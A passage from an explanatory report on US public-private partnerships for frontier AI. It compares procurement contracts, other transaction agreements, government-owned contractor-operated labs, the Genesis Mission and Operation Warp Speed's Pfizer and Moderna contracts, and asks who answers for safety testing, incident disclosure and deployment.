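# Public-private partnerships for frontier AI: who answers for safety testing, incident disclosure and deployment

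## Who is responsible for what when a government backs frontier AI

In a public-private partnership for frontier AI, a government funds, buys or directs work on frontier models, while a company or university builds them. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The sponsor is the government body that pays for the project or wants its product, and the operator is the company or university that does the daily work.

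Much of the case for such partnerships rests on security. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues interviewed more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society. They argue that a few private laboratories now face threats from foreign states that no company can meet alone. Their participants ranked sharing threat and incident information second in importance among security priorities, and public-private partnerships sixth. Several authors disclose that they work for firms that would gain business from the recommendations. Agreement that governments and companies should work together would still settle little about which of them is responsible for safety testing, incident disclosure and deployment.

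### The four duties

Someone must be responsible for each of four duties. Testing means finding out what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. Incident disclosure means telling the relevant people when an AI system causes serious harm, nearly does so, or escapes its intended limits. Deployment means putting a model to use inside the developer, with selected partners, in government or in public, and someone has to decide on each of those steps. Payment for harm means compensating the people the system injures.

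The word "owner" is too imprecise to describe responsibility here, because doing a task, checking it, deciding on it and paying for its failure are separate jobs. An operator's engineers may run the safety tests while an outside institute judges whether the tests were any good. An official may then decide that the results are good enough, and an insurer or the Treasury may pay if they were not. Checking is most valuable when done by an independent checker, a body that judges safety and answers to neither the sponsor nor the operator. Accountability is a further duty to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences for it. An official who has the authority to approve a release is not accountable for it if nobody can question, dismiss or sue them.

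Suppose the Department of Energy pays a company to build a model that finds flaws in the software running the electricity grid. The company tests the model. A utility hosts the trial, and the contract requires it to report incidents because its staff will see any trouble first. The Department approves the release. Six months later, the model shuts down a substation and a hospital loses power. The Treasury compensates the patients with taxpayers' money because the government had promised to cover the company's liability (an indemnity). Each party may have done its part competently, but nobody checked the company's tests, which missed the fault. The company lost nothing as a result, and taxpayers had no say in the tests.

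### The legal forms of partnership

How far a sponsor can perform or enforce these duties depends a good deal on the legal instrument it uses. A US agency has five main instruments, which differ in what the agency can control and what information it is entitled to.

The U.S. Code's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021) requires an agency to use a procurement contract when its principal purpose is to acquire property or services for the government's direct benefit or use. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 46* (2025), a chapter of the rulebook for federal purchasing, agencies buying commercial goods must rely on the seller's existing quality assurance instead of their own testing before delivery, unless buyers in that market customarily inspect during production. For commercial services, the contractor does all testing before delivery. An agency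 that subscribes to a company's existing model therefore probably relies on the company's own testing by default.

No federal contract may bar the government from inspecting, and agencies can always refuse goods that fall short of the contract. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *12.402 Acceptance* (2026) treats reliance on the seller's assurances as generally suitable for simple commercial products, but allows other inspection procedures where a product is complex or its use is critical. A frontier model fits the regulation's idea of a complex item fairly well because its qualities are "not wholly visible in the end item", so a buyer must establish them progressively through tests. The government can therefore obtain a right to test the model, but a contracting officer has to write it into the contract. These rules may change, since Part 12 is among the parts covered by the proposed rewrite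 that the law firm Wiley Rein analyzes in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has tried to write more of these responsibilities into its AI contracts. Its new contract clause took effect on October 19, 2026 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The agency issued it as a deviation from the standard rules, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, describes a clause that combines notice of a model change with access to the successor model and tests that the buyer runs.

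Much of this was open to bargaining, as the drafts show. An early version gave the government a license to use a contractor's system for "any lawful Government purpose", but GSA pulled back from that in the June 2026 version, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The June draft also required notice of incidents within 72 hours, according to PubKGroup. Its duties passed down the supply chain to model developers who may never have signed the main contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). But the draft applied only where a language model processes government data, so it protected the government as a customer and the public only incidentally.

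An other transaction agreement is exempt from most federal purchasing rules. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the parties as starting from a "blank sheet of paper". Officials write in whatever terms they think will protect the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* (2019) lists rules that do not apply, including federal cost accounting standards, the Contract Disputes Act and the Bayh-Dole Act, which gives the government certain rights in inventions it funds. Parts of the Freedom of Information Act still apply. With some exceptions, agreements that pay out more than $5 million must let GAO examine the parties' records. Beyond that, the sponsoring agency's control and access to information depend on the terms it negotiates.

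These agreements are attractive because they are faster and bring in firms that avoid ordinary government work. The Defense Department committed $1.8 billion through them in fiscal 2016 and over $18 billion in fiscal 2024. A prototype project qualifies if just one "nontraditional" defense contractor takes part, and GAO lists Microsoft as one. Of the 18 weapon programs GAO reviewed that began under these agreements, ten planned to switch to standard contracts for production. Officials said standard contracts give them more insight into a contractor's costs and reduce the risk of overpaying. They seem to have wanted flexibility while a design was unsettled and stricter rules once production began.

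Under a cooperative agreement, an agency transfers money or something else of value to support a public purpose, rather than to buy a product for its own use. The U.S. Code distinguishes it from a grant because both sides expect "substantial involvement" by the agency during the work. The statute does not specify what that involvement must include, so an agency might sit in on experiments and see results early, or it might do much less. The agency does not automatically end up with a model it can use or withhold.

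The management and operating contract gives the government the most control. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 17.6* (2026), a contractor runs a research, production or testing establishment that the government owns or controls, and keeps that work substantially separate from its other business. The two sides work closely on matters such as safety, security and cost, and contracting officers should ensure the government has "broad and continuing rights" to step into technical and managerial decisions. The contractor may not exercise regulatory powers or determine basic government policy. The agency reviews the contract at least every five years. According to the regulation, however, the work is so specialized that the government often has little ability to replace the contractor. Where that is true, the power to dismiss the contractor gives the government little control.

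An equity stake differs from the other arrangements because it is a property right, not an agreement about work. A shareholder gets the rights provided by company law and the terms of the shares, typically votes and financial reports, and sometimes a board seat. These do not include a right to test a model or to be told of an incident. A stake also gives the government a financial interest in the company's success, which can conflict with judging the company's safety. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* notes that the Trump administration has already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and that in early June 2026 Trump expressed interest in public stakes in the leading AI laboratories.

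### Three precedents and four views

Three American precedents dominate the argument over which form to use. Most of the Department of Energy's national laboratories, including Lawrence Livermore, which designs nuclear weapons, are government-owned and contractor-operated (GOCO): the government owns the site and equipment, and a contractor runs them under a management and operating contract. Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 program behind the American Covid vaccines, put public money into vaccines that private firms developed and bought doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work. The government used other transaction agreements for part of that effort; the Army alone committed $3.4 billion through them for the pandemic response in fiscal 2021. SEMATECH, founded in 1987, was a consortium in which American chipmakers and the Defense Department shared the cost of research on manufacturing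 methods, while the chipmakers kept competing to sell chips.

Each precedent has advocates who want to apply it to AI. Those who favor the GOCO model want frontier development on government-owned sites, where the sponsoring agency can see and direct the work. Supporters of the Warp Speed model would let companies build the systems and have the government set conditions as a buyer. Supporters of a consortium want rival companies to pool some of the work, probably including safety research, with public money and a government role in decisions. A fourth group follows none of these precedents and would keep the companies private and hold them to general law, enforced by regulators and courts whether or not the government is a customer.

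### Forecasting a government-led project

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports on a 2025 workshop in which six professional forecasters and five specialists in US AI policy tried to estimate how likely the more state-centered arrangements are. They met online for three hours, made estimates alone, saw one another's reasons and data on past technologies, discussed them, and estimated again. Their median forecasts averaged a 34% probability that a US-led project builds and acquires the first AI system able to speed up research on AI algorithms tenfold.

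Participants gave the 34% estimate on the assumption that such a system first appears in the United States by the end of 2035, so it is not the overall chance that Washington starts a project. They were very uncertain, with an average 90% interval of 11% to 61%. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy specialists 40%. The total breaks down as follows.

| Form of US-led project | Average forecast | What it covers |
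|---|---|---|
| Consortium | 14% | The government coordinates two or more laboratories |
| Single contractor | 9% | One private laboratory builds the system under a voluntary contract |
| Government laboratory | 4% | One government laboratory does the work from start to finish |
| Nationalized company | 4% | Work begins in a private laboratory and moves to a government one |
| Legal compulsion | 3% | The government forces one private laboratory to build the system |

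Four participants favored the consortium because the government would not want to pick a winner among competing companies. Four thought government laboratories were too far behind in talent and computing power to be the first to develop the most advanced AI.

A project counted as "US-led" only if the government decided when training started and stopped, acquired the finished model and chose how to use it. A company that sent the White House daily reports on a training run, which the president could halt, would not count if it then released the model itself. A law requiring companies to hand over a copy of certain finished models would not count either. The remaining 66% therefore includes outcomes with a great deal of government involvement, and three participants thought it more likely that Washington would acquire such a system after someone else had built it. The table's categories also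 fit the precedents loosely. A GOCO site such as Livermore counts as a government laboratory, and "consortium" means any government-led project with two or more laboratories, which is broader than SEMATECH and more firmly under state direction.

The forecast is only modest evidence. The organizers had compiled 35 past American innovations, and the share led by the government ranged from 23% for earlier AI developments to 78% for very large projects. Their statistical tool gave 59% when every category was weighted equally. Participants' estimates stayed well below that, and discussion barely changed them. Their answers date from 2025, when, according to the study, AI agents beat human experts at two-hour AI research tasks but lost to them on longer ones. The forecast is best read as a record of how divided informed people were before the events of 2026.

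### The position in December 2026

The United States has many separate ties between agencies and laboratories rather than a single state project to build frontier models. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission brings AI into the work of the national laboratories. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary way to give the government access to models before release.

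Some of these ties conflict. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* recounts that federal agencies were ordered to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company and the Pentagon disagreed over military use of its models. According to The Cairo Review, there were reports by early June that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's most capable model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

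## The case for government-owned laboratories run by contractors

Supporters of a single state project think it is dangerous to govern frontier AI through separate deals, because each company still guards its own models and decides when to release them. The best-known case for such a project is *IV. The Project* (2024), a chapter of *Situational Awareness* by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as capable as people at every kind of mental work. This was mainly a forecast, but he also thought a state project was the only sane choice among bad ones.

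### The argument for a state project

Security is the main argument for this arrangement. Aschenbrenner argues that no company can protect its model weights from a foreign state that has made stealing them its top priority. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model. Protecting them would take strict vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, work in rooms built for classified material, and guarded data centers. Only a government can provide some of these protections. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a similar finding by the research organization RAND that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing weights.

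For *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the firm Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists and toured a data center with former special forces operators to assess security. One operator said an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component. The facility is worth $2 billion by the report's estimate, and its head of security expected repairs to take at least six months. Inexpensive add-ons would block the cheapest versions of the attack, so the finding supports sharing threat information with companies about as well as it supports a state project. Harris and Harris also conclude that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, but outsiders cannot check much of their evidence because it comes from unnamed insiders and the text is heavily redacted.

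The second argument is about who should control the technology. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to be a weapon first, and he thinks no chief executive should control it. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American government, but the special governance structures of AI companies, he writes, "collapsed the first time they were tested". Harris and Harris want oversight in place before anyone needs it. The overseers would speak directly to researchers, because people on both sides complained that some companies' policy teams filter what officials hear. Staff would be required to report problems and legally protected when they did. The project would also need a way to halt development after a serious security breach, or if technical evidence suggested that people could not control the system.

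Supporters also expect a single project to end the commercial race. Aschenbrenner imagines a team that has ambiguous safety measurements and must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. A company with rivals close behind would find it hard to delay, while a merged project could use some of its lead to investigate. He doubts that ordinary regulation could keep up with such decisions, but admits he is not confident that the government would make them well.

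This argument is weaker than it looks, because merging American companies would not end the race with China. An official who believes China is three months behind has much the same reason to skip a test as an executive who believes this of a competitor. Harris and Harris reply that a longer lead gives researchers more time to learn how to control these systems. That is true only if the officials in charge choose to use the lead for safety work.

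The idea reached Congress in November 2024 as the first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners approved the report. It proposed multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies and a "DX" rating, which makes suppliers fill a project's orders before all lower-rated ones. The recommendation does not require anyone to test the resulting system or report accidents. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the government would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had more or less left the method to the executive branch.

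None of these proposals clearly calls for a government-owned laboratory. Aschenbrenner expects something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture, with a few hundred core researchers moving to a secure site. He points out that private firms help make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one, so his plan would leave an unusual amount in private hands. Harris and Harris think the Department of Energy is the most likely owner because it has experience with supercomputers, security and nonproliferation. But most of the energy and security specialists they asked, including some in government, thought the government would be bad at running the project day to day. Harris and Harris would limit the government to high-level supervision and close monitoring of security, control of the AI and the chain of command. A GOCO laboratory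 divides the work in roughly this way, and the Department of Energy has used such laboratories since it was created.

### Hanford and Los Alamos

This arrangement comes from the Manhattan Project. In 1942 the Army needed factories that it could not run itself, and the chemical company DuPont agreed to design, build and operate the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State. The government covered DuPont's costs and paid it a fee of one dollar. DuPont gave up patent rights and planned to leave after the war. Critics in the 1930s had called the company a merchant of death for its profits from the First World War, and its managers wanted to avoid that charge again. In return, the government took on the financial risk of a process that nobody had tried on an industrial scale. General Electric replaced DuPont in 1946, and the government continued to own the reactors and the land.

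DuPont worked at Hanford for a one-dollar fee, so it had little financial reason to rush or cut corners. It could afford those terms because it made its money elsewhere. OpenAI or Anthropic would be handing over its main business, so DuPont's fee is a poor guide to what such a company would accept today.

From 1943, the University of California held the contract for Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The university employed and paid the staff and bought supplies, while the Army owned the site and controlled security. Most of the university's regents did not know what the laboratory was for, and its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, answered in practice to General Leslie Groves. The university had no profit at stake, but it could not judge whether the work was safe. A nonprofit operator has one less motive to be careless, but someone else still has to check the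 work.

### How the modern contract works

Under today's management and operating contract, the government owns even the equipment that the contractor buys with contract money. The scientists work for the contractor, often a company that universities and engineering firms have set up to run the laboratory. When a new contractor takes over, most of the staff keep their jobs but change employers. A much smaller group of federal officials works at or near the site and oversees the contractor.

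The contractor runs the laboratory on federal money, typically drawn from a special bank account that the government funds, so it risks little of its own capital. The department can refuse to pay costs it considers unreasonable. The contractor also earns a fee, which is small compared with the laboratory's budget. At many laboratories the department sets annual goals, grades the contractor against them, and decides how much of the available fee it has earned. The grades cover management as well as science. A serious safety or security failure can cost the contractor the whole fee.

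The department sets safety rules for laboratories partly through their contracts. Its internal orders bind its own staff, but those meant for laboratories also include requirements for contractors, and each contract lists the orders the contractor must follow. The contracting officer can add an order to the list without the contractor's consent, but must first give the contractor a chance to explain how it would affect costs and work. The contractor must also maintain a safety management system that the department has approved, and the department can stop work it considers dangerous. Formal regulations, enforced with fines, also cover nuclear safety and worker safety.

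If a laboratory built frontier models, the department could use this tool to require every new model to pass a test of whether it could help someone design a pathogen. Officials could write an order, add it to the contracts and apply the same test at every laboratory without waiting for Congress. They could require incident reports in the same way. A regulator of private companies would usually need a statute before it could require either.

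The department can also take an order off the list or grant an exemption, and outsiders generally have no right to enforce the contract. Congress found this self-supervision inadequate for nuclear weapons sites. In 1988, a year before the FBI raided the Rocky Flats weapons plant, it created an outside adviser, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. An AI laboratory under the same kind of contract would have no such adviser unless Congress created one.

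A contract commonly starts with a term of about five years. The department can then extend it, sometimes as a reward for good performance, or hold a new competition. The University of California ran Los Alamos alone until 2006, when a consortium that included the university and the engineering company Bechtel took over. That consortium lost contract extensions after a 2014 accident involving a waste drum, and Triad National Security replaced it in 2018. Triad's members are the research organization Battelle, the Texas A&M University System and the University of California. The department punished failure, but the university has been part of every operator since 1943. This supports the warning in federal purchasing rules that such contractors are hard to replace.

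Replacing the contractor would probably be even harder at a frontier AI laboratory. The Energy Department could keep the building, the chips and the weights, but the people who understood the model might be gone by the time a new contractor took over. AI researchers have many job offers, unlike most of the weapons scientists at Los Alamos, who have few other places to do their work.

### The Genesis Mission

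The Energy Department already has a large AI program, the Genesis Mission, which President Trump started by executive order on November 24, 2025. The White House's order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the effort to the Manhattan Project, but its press release, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), names the Apollo program as the inspiration.

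Neither comparison fits very well, because the mission's purpose is to use AI in science. The White House order directs the Secretary of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, federal datasets, AI models and automated experiments in one platform. Researchers will use it to train models for particular scientific fields and to build AI agents that test hypotheses. The Secretary had 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on one of them. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) point out in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* that an executive order cannot create new funding or legal authority. They connect the early work with $150 million that Congress had already given the department for AI models, available through September 2026.

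The program grew quickly. On July 22, 2026, the Department of Energy chose 278 projects, according to its announcement, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). National laboratories lead 87 of them, universities 168, companies 19 and nonprofit organizations four. Selection only opened negotiations, and the department could still withdraw. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that the program drew more than 5,000 applications and that federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to the mission. Los Alamos and Sandia, another weapons laboratory, lead 13 projects on subjects such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, according to *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026).

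In October the department added 12 larger awards worth $159 million. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) uses "Super Intelligence" for work that includes simulating a fusion device, expanding a database of RNA structures and designing chips for extreme conditions. These are scientific applications, far from the general system Aschenbrenner has in mind. Some of the money may also have come at the expense of other science, though Darío Gil, who leads the mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

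Even $5 billion is small by industry standards. Harris and Harris cite an expectation that the largest cloud companies would spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, mostly for AI. They doubt that Congress would fund an entire superintelligence project unless a frightening demonstration came first. They propose keeping private investors and paying them from sales of any model that the project judges secure enough to sell. The government would pay directly for security, oversight and research on controlling AI, which investors have less reason to fund. A laboratory financed this way would still face commercial pressure to release models, because its investors would be paid from sales.

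For now, companies supply Genesis with much of its AI. The Department of Energy promises the research teams access to models from industry partners. In October, eleven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). The government owns the Genesis laboratories but the companies keep the frontier models, whereas at Hanford the government owned the essential technology and a company operated it.

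The mission's founding order is thorough about security, requiring the platform to meet federal rules on classification, supply chains and cybersecurity and calling for strict vetting of users and outside partners. But it does not require anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities before researchers use it, check that the model's safeguards work, or report incidents that an AI system causes. The Secretary's annual report must cover the platform's capabilities, its users, research results and partnerships, but it need not mention accidents.

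Laboratories still have to follow the safety rules in their contracts, even when an AI system directs an experiment. The Secretary could also write testing and reporting duties into the standard partnership agreements that the order calls for, but the order leaves that to the Secretary's discretion. Sokhansanj and Arnold worry most about biology, where AI and automated laboratories could make it easier to enhance dangerous pathogens. When they wrote in December 2025, the White House had withdrawn the 2024 policy on such research and had not finished a replacement. They also ask what would happen if private scientists combined federal models with their own laboratory work, which federal research rules might not cover.

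### A company's model inside a government laboratory

Frontier models had reached Los Alamos before Genesis began. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer there, for scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. This solves part of the security problem, because that copy runs on a government machine at a guarded site. But OpenAI keeps its own copies, so spies can still target the company.

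The management and operating contract at Los Alamos binds only Triad. The Energy Department can order Triad to stop using the model, but it gains no right to inspect OpenAI's safety tests, halt a training run or delay a public release. The department would need to secure those rights in an agreement with OpenAI. Hosting finished models therefore gives the state very little of the control that Aschenbrenner wants. For the state to have that control, the training and the people who do it would also have to move to the government site.

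### Apollo or Manhattan

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, favor a national program but reject the wartime model. Chessen works at RAND, and Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They calculate that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4% of national output a year, or about $100 billion today. They distinguish the Manhattan Project, a secret military effort to build one weapon, from Apollo, a public, civilian program with many uses. They argue that AGI would be useful across the economy, so the country that applies it most widely will gain the most.

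They also worry about public trust. By their count, nuclear power has killed only 11 people in the United States in 70 years, yet its association with weapons and the fear of radiation held it back. A secret military AI project could hold AI back in the same way. They propose spending heavily on safety research and education, and presenting the program to China as peaceful science.

A defender of GOCO laboratories can accept much of this. The GOCO contract does not make a laboratory secret or military. Fermilab, which studies particle physics, operates under the same type of contract as Los Alamos and publishes most of its work. Apollo itself relied on the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which NASA owns and the California Institute of Technology runs, for the probes that scouted the moon.

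The security argument might require secrecy, however. If a model's weights need the protection that Harris and Harris describe, its builders cannot publish much about how it works, and outside scientists will struggle to check the safety tests. Chessen and Martell think that AI knowledge has already spread too far to be contained. The case for a closed project depends on their being wrong, at least about the newest models.

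Openness would not remove the danger of provoking rivals. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and his co-authors argue in a paper quoted by Fortune (2025) that other states would act to stop an American drive for lasting superiority. Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, calls a race to AGI a "suicide race". Harris and Harris concede that the United States could not hide such a project because of its energy use, but they argue that China would also try to sabotage a private company close to superintelligence. That may be so, but a declared national race would give Beijing an earlier and clearer reason to act.

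### Who controls the controllers

Harris and Harris raise the serious objection that their own proposal could give a political appointee with a four-year term more power than any leader in history. They want several people to approve major decisions and the project to answer to elected officials, but they don't specify how many people or which decisions.

Aschenbrenner replies that the alternative is a private executive with the same power and fewer restraints. That comparison is fair only if the restraints on government still work inside the project. They worked badly in the Manhattan Project. He notes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about it, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials this time.

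The GOCO form helps only a little here. Defenders of university management have long argued that weapons scientists can give unwelcome technical advice more freely when a university employs them, and an AI laboratory might benefit too. But the contract mainly strengthens the government's control over the operator, and it gives Congress, the courts and the public no new way to hold the government accountable.

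### A weapons plant and a public product

The government was Hanford's only customer, deciding how much plutonium it wanted and keeping all of it. More than a billion people now use AI, for purposes that no sponsor could list in advance, and companies learn about many faults only from users after release. A closed laboratory would miss much of that information. Testing a model with a few thousand cleared staff might reveal little about how it would respond to a lonely teenager or a small business.

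Supporters expect civilian uses to come later. Aschenbrenner gives the example of Boeing, which built bombers for the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner. Harris and Harris want an "offramp" that would let safe capabilities into the market. But an airliner is a different machine from a bomber, and Boeing could leave the weapons out. A public chatbot could run on the same weights as the military system, with only training and filters to block the dangerous abilities. Each civilian release would then be a national security decision, and the Energy Department would in effect decide what software the public could buy.

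A frontier AI company would also find it hard to keep the laboratory's work separate from its other business, as the contractor is required to do. Universities do this easily, as DuPont did. But a frontier company sells the same model to as many customers as it can, and its researchers carry what they learn from one project to the next. The company could set up a separate staff for the government site, but that would divide the talent that made it worth hiring. If it did not, the government would be paying for research that also improved the company's commercial products, and would have to decide who owned the results.

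The GOCO arrangement fits best where the government is the only proper user, as with a model built for nuclear weapons design or offensive cyber operations. In those cases the sponsor wants control of the site, does not need commercial customers, and can impose safety orders through its existing contract. For a general model, the government would have to take over a consumer business along with the laboratory, or leave most frontier development outside the arrangement.

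## The case for public purchase of privately built systems, as in Operation Warp Speed

If the government bought AI systems from private companies, it would not have to take over a consumer business. The companies would keep their laboratories, models and customers, and would go on competing. The government would pay for some of the work, clear obstacles such as shortages of computing power, and promise to buy the results. A regulator outside the program would then judge whether each product is safe enough to use. Operation Warp Speed delivered Covid vaccines within a year on roughly these terms.

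The most explicit proposal to repeat the vaccine program for AI is economist and entrepreneur Sebastien Laye's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), in the Washington Examiner. Laye thinks a new Manhattan Project is not feasible, partly because the leading researchers work for a few private companies. He wants the government to set the goal of building an AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold, and to write the benchmarks and tests for it. The government would also fund a few ambitious projects in public laboratories and start-ups, coordinate computing power, guard against foreign spies and manage public disclosures. He is certain that the country would then have such a system within a year, but his only evidence for that timeline is the speed of the vaccine program.

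Laye does not mention guaranteed purchases or an outside regulator. Without an outside regulator, the government would write the tests for a system it was also paying people to finish quickly. The vaccine program separated those two roles more, so it is a better argument for public purchase than his article is.

### The structure of Operation Warp Speed

From May 2020, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Defense Department jointly led Operation Warp Speed, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2022). HHS had the vaccine specialists, but the pandemic overwhelmed its contracting staff. HHS could also use other transaction agreements only for advanced research and development, while the Defense Department could also use them for production. The Army therefore signed most of the large vaccine deals, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (2021).

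The program backed six vaccine candidates of three types. Pfizer and Moderna used messenger RNA, AstraZeneca and Janssen used modified viruses, and Novavax and Sanofi used proteins. Backing several technologies protected the program in case one failed. It also meant paying for vaccines Americans never used. The government committed about $3.1 billion to AstraZeneca and Sanofi, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized neither company's vaccine.

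Vaccine developers saved time largely by doing several steps at once. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) found that they followed traditional practices with some adaptations, such as overlapping trial phases with each other and with animal studies. Factories also began making doses before the trials ended, so that people could have them as soon as a vaccine proved effective. If a vaccine failed, the money spent on its doses would be lost, but no patient would receive them. The extra risk was therefore mostly financial, although contamination at Emergent BioSolutions' plant in Baltimore later ruined millions of doses.

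Vaccine factories also needed scarce materials and equipment. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, lets the president put defense orders first, and the government used it to move vaccine makers ahead of other customers. HHS reserved the right to give Moderna's development contract this priority. An AI program could use the same power to get chips or electrical equipment for a company building a system the government wanted.

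### The Pfizer and Moderna contracts

Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech paid for their own research and trials. On July 21, 2020, the U.S. government agreed to buy 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, or $19.50 each. Under the Army Contracting Command's *Technical Direction Letter for Medical CRBN Defense Consortium* (2020), the government would pay only for doses Pfizer delivered, and Pfizer could deliver them only after the FDA had approved or authorized the vaccine.

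Moderna was a much smaller company with no product on the market. In April 2020 the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the part of HHS that funds defenses against pandemics, agreed to pay Moderna's development costs plus a fixed fee, up to a total of $483 million. In July the agency added funding for a trial with 30,000 participants, which brought the award to about $955 million, according to a Moderna statement quoted by Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns on drug patents and prices. Moderna also raised $1.3 billion from investors to start manufacturing before it knew whether the vaccine worked, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *BARDA pledges another $472M for Moderna COVID-19 vaccine effort*.

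A separate contract in August bought 100 million Moderna doses for up to $1.525 billion. The Army Contracting Command (2020) set the price at $12.25 a dose, plus $3 if the FDA authorized or licensed the vaccine by January 31, 2021. That $300 million bonus rewarded speed. It was a reasonable incentive only because the FDA, which had no share in the money, decided whether the vaccine was good enough.

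Moderna's development contract gave officials far more access and control than Pfizer's purchase agreement did.

| Subject | Pfizer purchase agreement, July 2020 | Moderna development contract, April 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Trial results | Interim and final updates, in a format Pfizer chose | Weekly reports while volunteers enrolled, and raw data on request |
| Applications to the FDA | Copies of the applications | Drafts 15 business days before filing, with written answers to officials' concerns |
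| Problems | Notice of anything likely to shift the schedule by a week or more | Incident reports within 48 hours, including breaches of trial standards that had no effect on cost or schedule |
| Ownership | The delivered doses | All materials and vaccine made or acquired with public money |
| Power to halt | No stop-work orders unless a law, regulation or court required one | Formal "go/no go" reviews at several points |

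BARDA staff could comment on Moderna's trial plans before the company finalized them, visit its sites, and attend the final briefings of FDA inspections. Moderna also needed approval for press releases about the work. But Pfizer did not have to write custom reports, and it could decide whether to adopt extra security measures that the government requested. In Pfizer's agreement, the section for safety and environmental requirements reads "Intentionally Left Blank". According to another passage, the Army's medical research command did not need to regulate the trials because the FDA and HHS already did.

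Pfizer also kept its inventions and data. The government received no license to the inventions and no "march-in" rights, which can let an agency require the owner of a publicly funded invention to license it to others. The reason given in the agreement is that the government was not paying for the research.

The government's rights over Moderna's work are less clear. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wanted other factories to make the vaccine, argues that BARDA obtained step-by-step manufacturing instructions and unlimited rights to data that Moderna first produced with contract money. But the contract restricts the use of information Moderna had developed at private expense, and it bars the government from reverse engineering the company's materials to reproduce that information. It is unclear how much of the manufacturing information officials could lawfully have given to a competitor.

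Pfizer also had a different kind of contract, an other transaction agreement, while Moderna told Axios that its contracts followed the ordinary federal purchasing rules. That probably explains some of the difference in oversight. But GAO found that the vaccine agreements included custom terms on intellectual property, technical data and documents for regulators, so the Army could have asked Pfizer for more. Pfizer had less reason to agree because it could pay for development itself.

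A leading AI company would bargain more like Pfizer than Moderna, because it has investors and paying customers and could turn down a government contract that came with daily check-ins and outside comments on its test plans. Supporters of public purchase can answer that AI companies also want help with electricity, chips and protection from foreign spies, and that officials could make safety reporting a condition of that help.

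### Contracting through an intermediary

The Army made its July 2020 agreement with Pfizer through Advanced Technology International (ATI), a South Carolina firm that manages groups of companies, universities and nonprofit organizations seeking government work in a particular field. The Army chose Pfizer and then instructed ATI to issue the agreement. One of ATI's groups, a consortium for medical defense, had held a general agreement with the Army since 2016, with an estimated ceiling of $10 billion, so officials could add a vaccine project to it without negotiating every term from scratch.

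This saved a lot of time. GAO calculated that the six vaccine agreements made in response to the pandemic took a median of 54 days from request for proposals to award. The median was nearly ten months in an earlier sample of the Defense Department's other transaction agreements.

The consortium's general agreement contained standard clauses on reporting, termination, stop-work orders, financial records, patents, data and publications. Pfizer negotiated replacements for all of them, and its version took precedence wherever the two conflicted. Some checks remained, including GAO's right to examine the company's records for three years after the final payment. The agreement also confirmed that a federal law shielded Pfizer from most lawsuits over the vaccine.

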